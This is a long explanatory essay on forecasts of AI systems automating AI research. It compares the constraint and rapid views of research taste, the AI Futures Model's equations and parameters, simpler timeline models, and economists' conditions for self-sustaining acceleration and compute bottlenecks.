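By OpenAI's own account, people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, as the constraint view predicts.

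The date could also slip for reasons unrelated to taste. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and it says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Other companies have the same goal but less firm dates. Anthropic is publishing work on automated researchers for AI safety. Clark describes Google DeepMind as the most cautious of the three, because it says only that safety research should be automated "when feasible". He adds that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research, and argues that this much money should produce at least some progress. That seems reasonable, but funding and deadlines are evidence that companies are trying, and the disagreement over taste is about whether they will succeed.

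### From scored tasks to open questions

Most of the progress Clark describes came on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Two examples are SWE-bench, the software-repair test that Reed criticised, and CORE-Bench, in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. Neither test requires an AI to decide what is worth finding out. The best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in spring 2026, and the best score on CORE-Bench rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months.

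The gap was wider on a task closer to real research. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent tries to improve a small language model's score by training it further. In April 2026 the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human teams had trained. Clark says it isn't clear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. He also acknowledges that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to machine invention.

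Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggests that this difference explains why so many researchers at AI companies expect AI to surpass them. He thinks they have watched AI become dramatically better at engineering and infrastructure and have extended that trend to their whole job. He still expects AI to surpass people at engineering within a few years. But he thinks this will make experiments much easier without changing the nature of the models, so good ideas will become more valuable relative to good execution.

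Anthropic's best counterexample is a project in which Claude agents designed their own experiments. The agents were given the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

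Patel replies that AI companies don't need the open-ended questioning that sceptics have in mind. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He argues that answers in mathematics matter mostly because they deepen understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. Working through thousands of minor conjectures would be of limited use to mathematicians, but the equivalent in machine learning would be very valuable.

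This reply is good as long as small experiments predict the results of full-sized ones. A company can score thousands of ideas on small models but can afford very few full-sized training runs, so someone has to judge which small results to trust. In Anthropic's safety project, for example, a method that scored well on the small version did not transfer cleanly.

### Who gains from the forecast

AI companies benefit if people believe their products will soon improve themselves, because the belief attracts investors and recruits. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, issued its warning as it prepared to go public.

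The same essay contains things a sales pitch would probably leave out. Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and that it would expect to do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. It published the unflattering 20% result, and one of its three scenarios is that progress stalls because good judgment doesn't come from more computing power and data. Clark says he reached his conclusion reluctantly and mainly from public information, which readers can check.

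Forecasters outside the companies have less to gain from such claims, and several are now more confident than Clark was in May. But their evidence is not entirely independent of the companies. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the largest single influence on their new forecast, and METR's estimate concerns work inside Anthropic. METR's independence makes its estimate more credible, but another group would need similar access to repeat the assessment.

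Their forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then, in November, they found that their forecasts had been too slow. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a chance of under 4% to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied.

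## What each view predicts about the speed of progress

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on the AI Futures Model, a set of equations that it released in December 2025 and has revised several times since. The most relevant parameters are how much good research taste is worth, how much of it AI will have once it can do all the coding, and how quickly AI's taste will improve after that. Supporters of the constraint view and the rapid view could use the same equations with different values for these parameters and get very different speeds of progress.

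The model has three stages. AI takes over coding, then its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, and finally it improves itself without human researchers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the most important number for a fast explosion is the rate at which taste improves as AI becomes more generally capable. Almost nobody had publicly studied that rate at the time.

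### Automating coding

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which combines the computing power a company uses for training with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new algorithm lets the company train an equally good model on a tenth of the chips, effective compute rises tenfold without the company buying more chips. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding, until the Automated Coder can do all of it.

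To predict when that milestone will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it requires. They first relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. But nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without programmers, so in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

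Kokotajlo's uplift figures imply that AI would do all the coding by the spring of 2028. He estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, an uplift of 2, and he expects the Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of about 20. He assumes that the gain over working without AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

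All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo treats as a reason for more confidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### Why faster coding runs out of effect

The model captures the shortage of chips for experiments with a formula for experiment throughput, the rate at which a company gets through experiments:

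*X* = (*aC*^r + (1 − *a*)*L*^r)^(1/r)

*C* stands for experimental compute raised to the power 0.65, and *L* for coding labour raised to the power 0.5. Powers below 1 mean that doubling an input yields less than double the benefit. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *r* describes how easily one can replace the other. The forecasters' central estimate of *r* is about −0.155, and because it is negative, no amount of coding labour can fully make up for a shortage of compute.

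If *a* is 0.7 and *C* and *L* both start at 1, a hundred times as much coding labour multiplies throughput by only 1.8. Ten thousand times as much multiplies it by 2.9, and unlimited coding labour multiplies it by ten. The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. The forecasters are very unsure about the real ceiling, and their 90% interval for the effect of unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

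In the model, research effort equals throughput multiplied by taste, so a company that doubles its taste doubles its research effort, however few chips it has. This is why the model's later stages depend heavily on taste.

Research effort improves the company's algorithms, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *S* grows at a rate of *S*^(1 − β) × research effort, where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves AI's taste, and better taste in turn increases research effort.

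### A scale for taste

The forecasters measure taste relative to the median researcher at an AI company, whose taste they set at 1. Their original model gave a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning that this researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The model assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Since the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, that factor is about 1.5.

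The figure of 3.7 is a judgment, since nobody has measured taste across a whole research staff. The forecasters do have a survey, which suggested that a standard deviation of taste near the top of the human range is worth about as much as one nearer the middle, but only 12 people responded. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate for the top researcher to 4 after seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark. Kokotajlo already used 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35.

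The true range of taste could be much wider. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short argument posted online, includes a guess that the very best researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, compared with about 2.2 times in the original model. If the ratio were ten and the rest of the curve kept its shape, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, instead of 3.7 times.

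The model places AI on the same scale. An AI's position, in standard deviations above the median researcher, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

position = slope × log(effective compute) + constant

The constant determines how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and the slope determines how quickly that taste improves. Every tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by the same number of standard deviations and so multiplies its taste by the same factor. Lifland's estimate of the slope rose from 2.1 to 2.3 in August, while Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3.

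During the second stage, AI replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is modeled as the average taste of the remaining people and AI. The average rises slowly at first, because replacing the weakest researchers changes little. It rises faster once most of the company relies on AI's judgment. The stage ends when AI becomes the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### The taste-only singularity

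In the third stage, AI's taste keeps improving while ideas keep getting harder to find, and the speed of progress depends on which effect is stronger. In the median case of December 2025, doubling effective compute improved AI's taste by about 19%. But after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, the company needed about 24% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, so better taste alone could not sustain that rate.

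If taste had improved by more than 24%, each doubling of research speed would have taken less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. The size of the gap determines how quickly the doublings shorten or lengthen. In the scenario AI 2027, each took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last, while in the median case of the new model each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the two series look like this:

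| Doubling | Research speed afterwards | Time taken (total) if each takes 0.7 times as long | Time taken (total) if each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 12 months (12) | 12 months (12) |
| 2nd | 4 times | 8.4 months (20.4) | 14.4 months (26.4) |
| 3rd | 8 times | 5.9 months (26.3) | 17.3 months (43.7) |
| 5th | 32 times | 2.9 months (33.3) | 24.9 months (89.3) |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 0.5 months (38.9) | 61.9 months (311.5) |

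If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If the doublings lengthen instead, a thousandfold increase in research speed takes about 26 years. Research effort still grows, but not as fast as the problems get harder, so the algorithms improve more and more slowly.

Nobody expects the doublings to keep getting shorter forever. The model includes an upper limit on taste, and since August 2026 it has also included the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. In the table, the tenth doubling takes two weeks, which leaves very little time for training. Adding retraining time made the model's explosions somewhat slower and reduced the chance of the fastest ones.

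The two sides disagree about how quickly AI's research taste improves. Under the strong version of the constraint view, it barely improves, because AI learns little about taste from anything inside a data centre. Under the weak version, it improves, but too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems. Supporters of the rapid view expect taste to improve fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last.

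Fairly small changes in the estimates can determine whether a forecaster predicts that each doubling will take more or less time than the last. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. Changing only the two taste parameters, the slope and the value of the best human researcher, to Lifland's August values lowers that ratio to about 1.07. Using Kokotajlo's values lowers it to about 0.9, so the doublings get shorter. This calculation is rough because the forecasters also disagree about other parameters, but it shows how much the predictions depend on numbers that nobody had measured when the forecasters first chose them.

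In December 2025, 38% of the model's simulations contained a taste-only singularity, and in 17% the doublings shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the share with a taste-only singularity had risen to 51% by October 2026. Their own measurements of taste would raise it to 88%.

Progress can still be fast in a simulation without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps buying chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. With Lifland's original settings, the median simulation took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best people at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

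### How the dates have moved

In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. With median settings, one of the models behind AI 2027 had predicted a superhuman coder by January 2027. The AI Futures Model put the same milestone in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a lower estimate of how much partial automation would speed up research. The older model left out the growing difficulty of software improvements, and a programming error made partly automated research look too productive. Counting the chips that experiments need added about a year, slower expected growth in chips and staff added about another, and smaller revisions together added about one more.

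AI then progressed faster than the forecasters had expected. Before the spring revisions, Lifland told AXRP that his dates might already be too late, and mentioned the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding product. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and made Lifland's date of mid-2032 earlier by a similar amount.

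METR's report on Anthropic then largely prompted the November forecast, which put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That is earlier than the date Kokotajlo's uplift figures had given three months before for automating coding alone. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they don't predict what will happen if governments or companies decide to slow down.

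The forecasters have also estimated the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. Early in 2026, Lifland's median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half, while the model produced five years with Lifland's settings. Lifland's estimate is shorter than the model's mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and manufacture of chips and the economy as a whole. He is far from certain about the two years, and his 80th percentile is ten years or a little more.

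Halstead limits how long the model's slowest simulations can take, to allow for faster chip production. But he also gives a 25% chance that some overlooked bottleneck will stretch the period after the Automated Coder to at least six months. The forecasters had at first overlooked the time needed for retraining, and he suspects there are other bottlenecks they haven't noticed.

Readers can't work out these intervals by subtracting one median date from another. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put the Automated Coder in 2032 and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task in 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The numbers differ because both steps could take far longer than expected. For example, if the first step is equally likely to take two, four or six years, and the second step is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, their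 medians are four years and two years. But the median for both steps together is seven years, so the median dates of the two milestones are three years apart, even though the median length of the second step is two years.

### A forecast without taste

Thomas Kwa tried to find out how much of this complexity a forecast needs. In February 2026, after about 15 hours of work, he published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa objected mainly to the larger model's reliance on time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move that model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

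Kwa's model uses a single number, *f*, for the share of AI research that AI can do, without separating taste from engineering. This share approaches 100% as effective compute rises but never reaches it. If people concentrate on the rest, their labour is 1 / (1 − *f*) times as productive, so automating 99% of the work has the same effect as employing 100 times as many researchers.

Extra labour has sharply diminishing returns in this model too. The model raises labour to a power, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 under Kwa's assumptions. With a power of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as productive. Growth in computing power contributes more, and Kwa assumes that it continues at a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and then slows.

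The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035 most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research as at the start of 2026. Kwa concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even if its taste never becomes superhuman. This counts against the view that a shortage of taste will keep progress close to its present speed, since in his model ordinary growth in chips and automation is enough to produce very large changes.

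The model assumes, however, that AI takes over nearly all the judgment in research as well as the coding. If people still had to do a tenth of the work because it required taste, *f* would stop at 90%, and automation could never speed up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would. Supporters of the constraint view could accept Kwa's equations but reject that assumption.

METR's model also can't show how fast progress would be after AI surpasses the best researchers. In its equations, research speeds up only through more automation, staff or chips, not through superhuman taste. Kwa therefore gives dates for automation but not for superintelligence, and notes that progress could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

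### Doubts about the taste formulas

Kwa also wrote a summary of the AI Futures Model, in which he questioned how it treats the best researchers. The model averages taste across the staff, but in practice a few people set directions for everyone else. In a company of 1,000 people, three researchers with a taste of 3.7 would raise the average by less than 1% if everyone else had a taste of 1. If those three decided what everyone worked on, the company's taste might be much closer to 3.7.

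The modellers accepted the point. They had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. A more realistic version would also need to track how much computing power each researcher controls and how well human and AI judgment complement each other. Replacing the average would probably make AI's contribution arrive later and more suddenly, because an AI with the taste of a median researcher would add little while the best people were choosing the experiments, but a great deal once it surpassed them.

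Kwa also doubted the model's estimates for levels of taste that no human has. The model's next milestone after the Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI about nine standard deviations above the median researcher. The original formula implies that its ideas would be about 50 times as good as the median researcher's (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 51). Kwa said he had no idea whether that was right. No human example could settle the question, because on a bell curve only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median.

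The answer is also very sensitive to the estimate for the best human researchers. If they have 4 times the median researcher's taste, the AI is 64 times as good as the median researcher instead of 51, and Halstead's estimate of 4.35 gives 82. A guess in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* implies 50 times the median's taste, which under the same formula would make the AI more than 100,000 times as good as the median researcher.

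The modellers reply that they use the formula mainly as an approximation around the human range, where their small survey supports it, and that the model's upper limit makes taste rise more slowly beyond that range. But the speed of an explosion depends on the period after AI surpasses the best researchers, and the survey provides no evidence about that period.

The best argument for a high limit on taste is in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, which points out that the best researchers have much better taste than those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brain size, genes and experience. If such small differences matter so much, an AI that differed far more from human brains could have far better taste still. This is a good reason to think that taste can go well beyond the human level, but it gives little indication of how much extra computing power or research each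 further step would take. The model can't predict a speed without that figure.

A reply to the same argument cautiously suggested that, once better taste is taken into account, a tenfold improvement in algorithms might be worth about 20 times as much research labour instead of ten. The reply also proposed training taste by having AI predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than a person could practise on, and then checking the predictions.

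The model ties AI's taste to its general capability, so taste improves whenever effective compute rises. Sourbut's account of taste as a stock that wears out implies that taste should also depend on how many recent experiments the AI has learned from. If he is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress both by limiting the number of experiments and by limiting how much taste AI could gain from them.

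### Before and after the Automated Coder

The year before the Automated Coder arrives may look much the same on both views. If the gain from AI coding doubles every five months and ends at an uplift of 20, the uplift a year earlier is between 4 and 5. Supporters of the constraint view can accept these figures, so even a large rise in coding speed would not show which view is right. Changes in AI's research taste over the same year would be better evidence.

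The table below uses Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates for the rapid view. Lambert and the other sceptics give few numbers, so the entries for the constraint view follow from their arguments.

| Period | Constraint view | Rapid view |
|---|---|---|
| Year before AI does all the coding | Coding becomes several times faster; AI's taste lags well behind that of good researchers | Coding becomes several times faster; AI's taste reaches the level of a median researcher |
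| First year after | People still choose the experiments and interpret the results; extra coding labour helps less and less | AI's taste overtakes that of most researchers and matches the best by about the end of the year |
| Second year after | Progress depends on new chips and human judgment; doublings of research speed do not get shorter | Doublings of research speed get shorter; superintelligence arrives in the second half of the year |

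## Whether speeding up part of research is enough

A company whose AI has weak research taste could still run an enormous number of copies to write code around the clock and keep every chip busy with experiments. Supporters of the constraint view and the rapid view first disagree about whether this would make up for the weak taste. The former expect a large but temporary boost, while the latter expect the boost to compound, or at least to last until AI's taste improves.

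### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question by tracing a single improvement in a company's algorithms through the loop of recursive self-improvement. The improvement produces a more capable model, which adds to the company's research effort (everything that goes into research, including people, AI agents and experiments). The extra effort then leads to further improvements in the algorithms. If these are larger than the first, progress keeps getting faster without new staff or chips, but if they are smaller, the effect fades.

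Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

For example, suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 4%, that each 1% gain in capability adds 0.2% to research effort, and that each 1% increase in effort raises efficiency by another 1%. The original 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and the effect dies away. If each 1% gain in capability added 0.3% to research effort instead, the original 1% would lead to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and so on.

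The return to research accounts for ideas getting harder to find. One can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, and assumes that research effort has also tripled every year, since staff and chips have both grown about that fast. The return is therefore about 1, meaning that companies have had to triple their research effort to triple efficiency.

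The economists use the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, to estimate how much capability rises with efficiency. Across models, tripling the computing power used for training is associated with a rise of about seven points, and the economists assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

These two estimates determine how much each ECI point must raise research effort. If staff and chips stop growing, AI alone has to supply the next tripling of research effort within about seven ECI points, so each point must raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

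Cunningham and colleagues gauge how close companies are by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. Studies at the time of that release didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

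The true figure for that period is probably below 9%. The engineers may well have overestimated the benefit, and quadrupling their productivity would less than quadruple research effort, because research also depends on chips. But the figure is an average over 16 points, and the response may have risen during that period. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the first 12 would have added about 6% and each of the last four about 19%. That split is invented, but the economists do think the response is rising, and they note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

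The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in effort, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a response of 9% would be enough.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but newer systems are probably getting close. The calibration therefore fits the constraint view's account of the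 present but does little to rule out the rapid view's forecast.

Extra staff and chips may not help a company reach the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar condition, and in the simplest version of its model, these resources speed up progress without affecting whether it sustains itself. A single company's figures can also be misleading, because companies learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither company could sustain the acceleration alone, but together they would have a total of 1.1, which exceeds the threshold.

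### Weak taste as a shortage of labour

Taste affects the middle term of the condition, which is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as an example of why this response might fall. If agents can help with only some parts of research, the human labour needed for the rest becomes the bottleneck.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated how severe such a bottleneck could be. About a third of research spending across the economy goes on things other than labour. Jones supposes that machines do all the work this third pays for and become infinitely productive at it. If research tasks depend on one another as much as they do in a typical scientific field, research as a whole becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the work makes it 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved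 on the remaining work makes it 1.5 times as fast again.

The maximum speed of research rises steeply as AI takes over human tasks. If AI also became infinitely good at a quarter of them, research could go up to 4 times as fast. If it became infinitely good at 90% of them, research could go up to 225 times as fast.

These ceilings are too high for AI research. They are calculated as if every non-human input, including experiments, were free and a company could hire more people for the remaining tasks at the going wage. Such hiring would be difficult if the remaining task required the judgment of a few exceptional researchers. But even a much lower ceiling would allow a very large speed-up, so weak research taste could prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still leave progress much faster than it is today.

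The ceiling on the speedup also stays fixed only if the share of research done by humans stays fixed. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which sufficiently fast automation produces an explosion even though some tasks are always hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### What more copies can do

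Davidson and Eth's argument for a software intelligence explosion relies mainly on growth in the number of AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. The outcome depends on a ratio called *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If *r* is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

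Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the history of AI research to estimate *r* in three subfields, and got values between 1.2 and 1.9. If extra researchers never duplicated one another's work, an *r* of 1.2 would make each doubling of software efficiency take about 11% less time than the last, and an *r* of 1.9 about 28% less. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, cite these estimates and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress.

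This is good support for the rapid view of what happens after full automation, although the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. But the calculation assumes full automation, so it can't show that many copies would make up for poor judgment.

Models of this kind also count researchers but ignore how good they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says these models describe a "labour explosion" and treats their predictions as something of a lower bound on the speed of progress, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

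*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the quantity of research labour isn't all that matters. If it were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which weak researchers can't replace strong ones.

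The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on each chip. If only efficiency grows, many AI researchers end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. Growth in capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving fewer for each. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough, and whichever grows more slowly limits its speed.

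Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1:

| | What has to double | Doublings for each doubling of total research | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The most research possible with unlimited AI labour | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | The supply of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80%. On these figures, a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than tasks AI can't do. This supports the view that an intelligence explosion would be rapid, because AI that lacked research taste would be unable to do some research tasks.

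However, the capability estimate may not capture taste well. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon and an assumption about how many longer tasks exist. If judging a research direction is hard for reasons other than the time it takes, AI's progress on longer tasks would overstate its progress on taste. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

The efficiency estimate is no more reliable. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model would.

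### Growth spurts

AI may also improve some parts of training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show the effect with a system that needs two processes, each of which uses computing power. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and their costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose that both start at 1 and that AI can improve only the second:

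| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency | Share of the cost from the first process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 100% |

Making the second process ten times as efficient nearly doubles overall efficiency, from 0.5 to 0.91. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, and no further gain can lift the total above 1. The loop might satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, but then it would stall, a pattern the economists call a growth spurt.

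A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit. For instance, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

Some researchers expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster or getting better answers out of them. New network architectures take much more compute to test, so researchers must rely more on judgment when choosing which to try. If finding new architectures is the part that depends on taste, this is a small example of the constraint view, in which AI makes rapid progress on everything except the part that comes to account for almost all of the cost.

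The calculation also shows that taste would become more valuable. At the start, doubling *A*₁ raises overall efficiency by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67. After AI has made the second process ten times as efficient, doubling *A*₁ raises overall efficiency by 83%, from 0.91 to 1.67. A company would then have a strong reason to move its people and its best AI systems to the first process, and the stall would end once either could improve it.

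### Shallow and deep improvements

The growth-spurt model assumes that AI can't improve one of the processes at all. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, let AI contribute everywhere, but only up to a certain depth. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach any apple, given enough time, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach a share *λ* of the apples, then

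apples remaining = *λ* × e^−(human effort + agent effort) + (1 − *λ*) × e^−(human effort)

where effort takes account of how fast each of them picks. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples, those on the low branches, and that people have already picked half of the apples at every height. That leaves 30% of the original total on the low branches and 20% on the high ones. An agent that clears the low branches leaves 20%, which is better than the 25% that people would leave by putting in the same amount of work again. But "two agents are not as good as two humans", as Cunningham and Shetty put it, because running the agent a second time achieves nothing, whereas a third round of human work would leave 12.5%.

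Running more copies of AI agents can't make up for limits on what the agents can do. Each new generation produces a jump in progress, and then research returns to the human pace until a better model arrives.

The best illustration is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. People made the deep contributions, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. Muon cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. Two contributions made with AI's help each cut the time by about 1%, one by using faster library code and the other by combining two operations on the chip.

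In a separate project based on a similar small model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Most of these adjusted existing settings. Karpathy had missed these improvements, and he described them as real but not yet groundbreaking research.

METR later measured how much agents gain from a larger budget on the same kind of problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

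These results support the constraint view for the agents of early and mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about deep insight than they appear to be, because large gains in the contest didn't always require it. One contestant cut the time by 30% by using a technique someone else had developed. An agent that remembers the literature well might do the same, which is close to Clark's argument that persistence can achieve a lot.

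The model also allows for an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms produce agents that can find harder improvements, and progress sustains itself if enough improvements are only slightly beyond the agents' current ability. If the improvements they find make them only a little more capable, they stop until people improve the next AI model. Nobody knows how many useful improvements are just beyond the agents' ability, but that ability can grow quickly. In the spring of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as solving the easiest of a long list of open problems, and by the autumn AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

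### Scarce chips

Even agents with excellent taste have to test their ideas, and it's not clear to what extent more thought can replace more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by buying far more chips per researcher, this would suggest that chips and researchers can largely substitute for each other.

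When researchers became 1% more expensive relative to chips, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per researcher. This means the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, and a value above 1 means that labour can largely replace computing power. The number of AI researchers could then grow without hitting a fixed limit set by the number of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. Companies may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as their biggest ones, and each such experiment took more computing power as those models grew. On this assumption, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments, and a software explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. In that case, human researchers could have caused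 one without AI.

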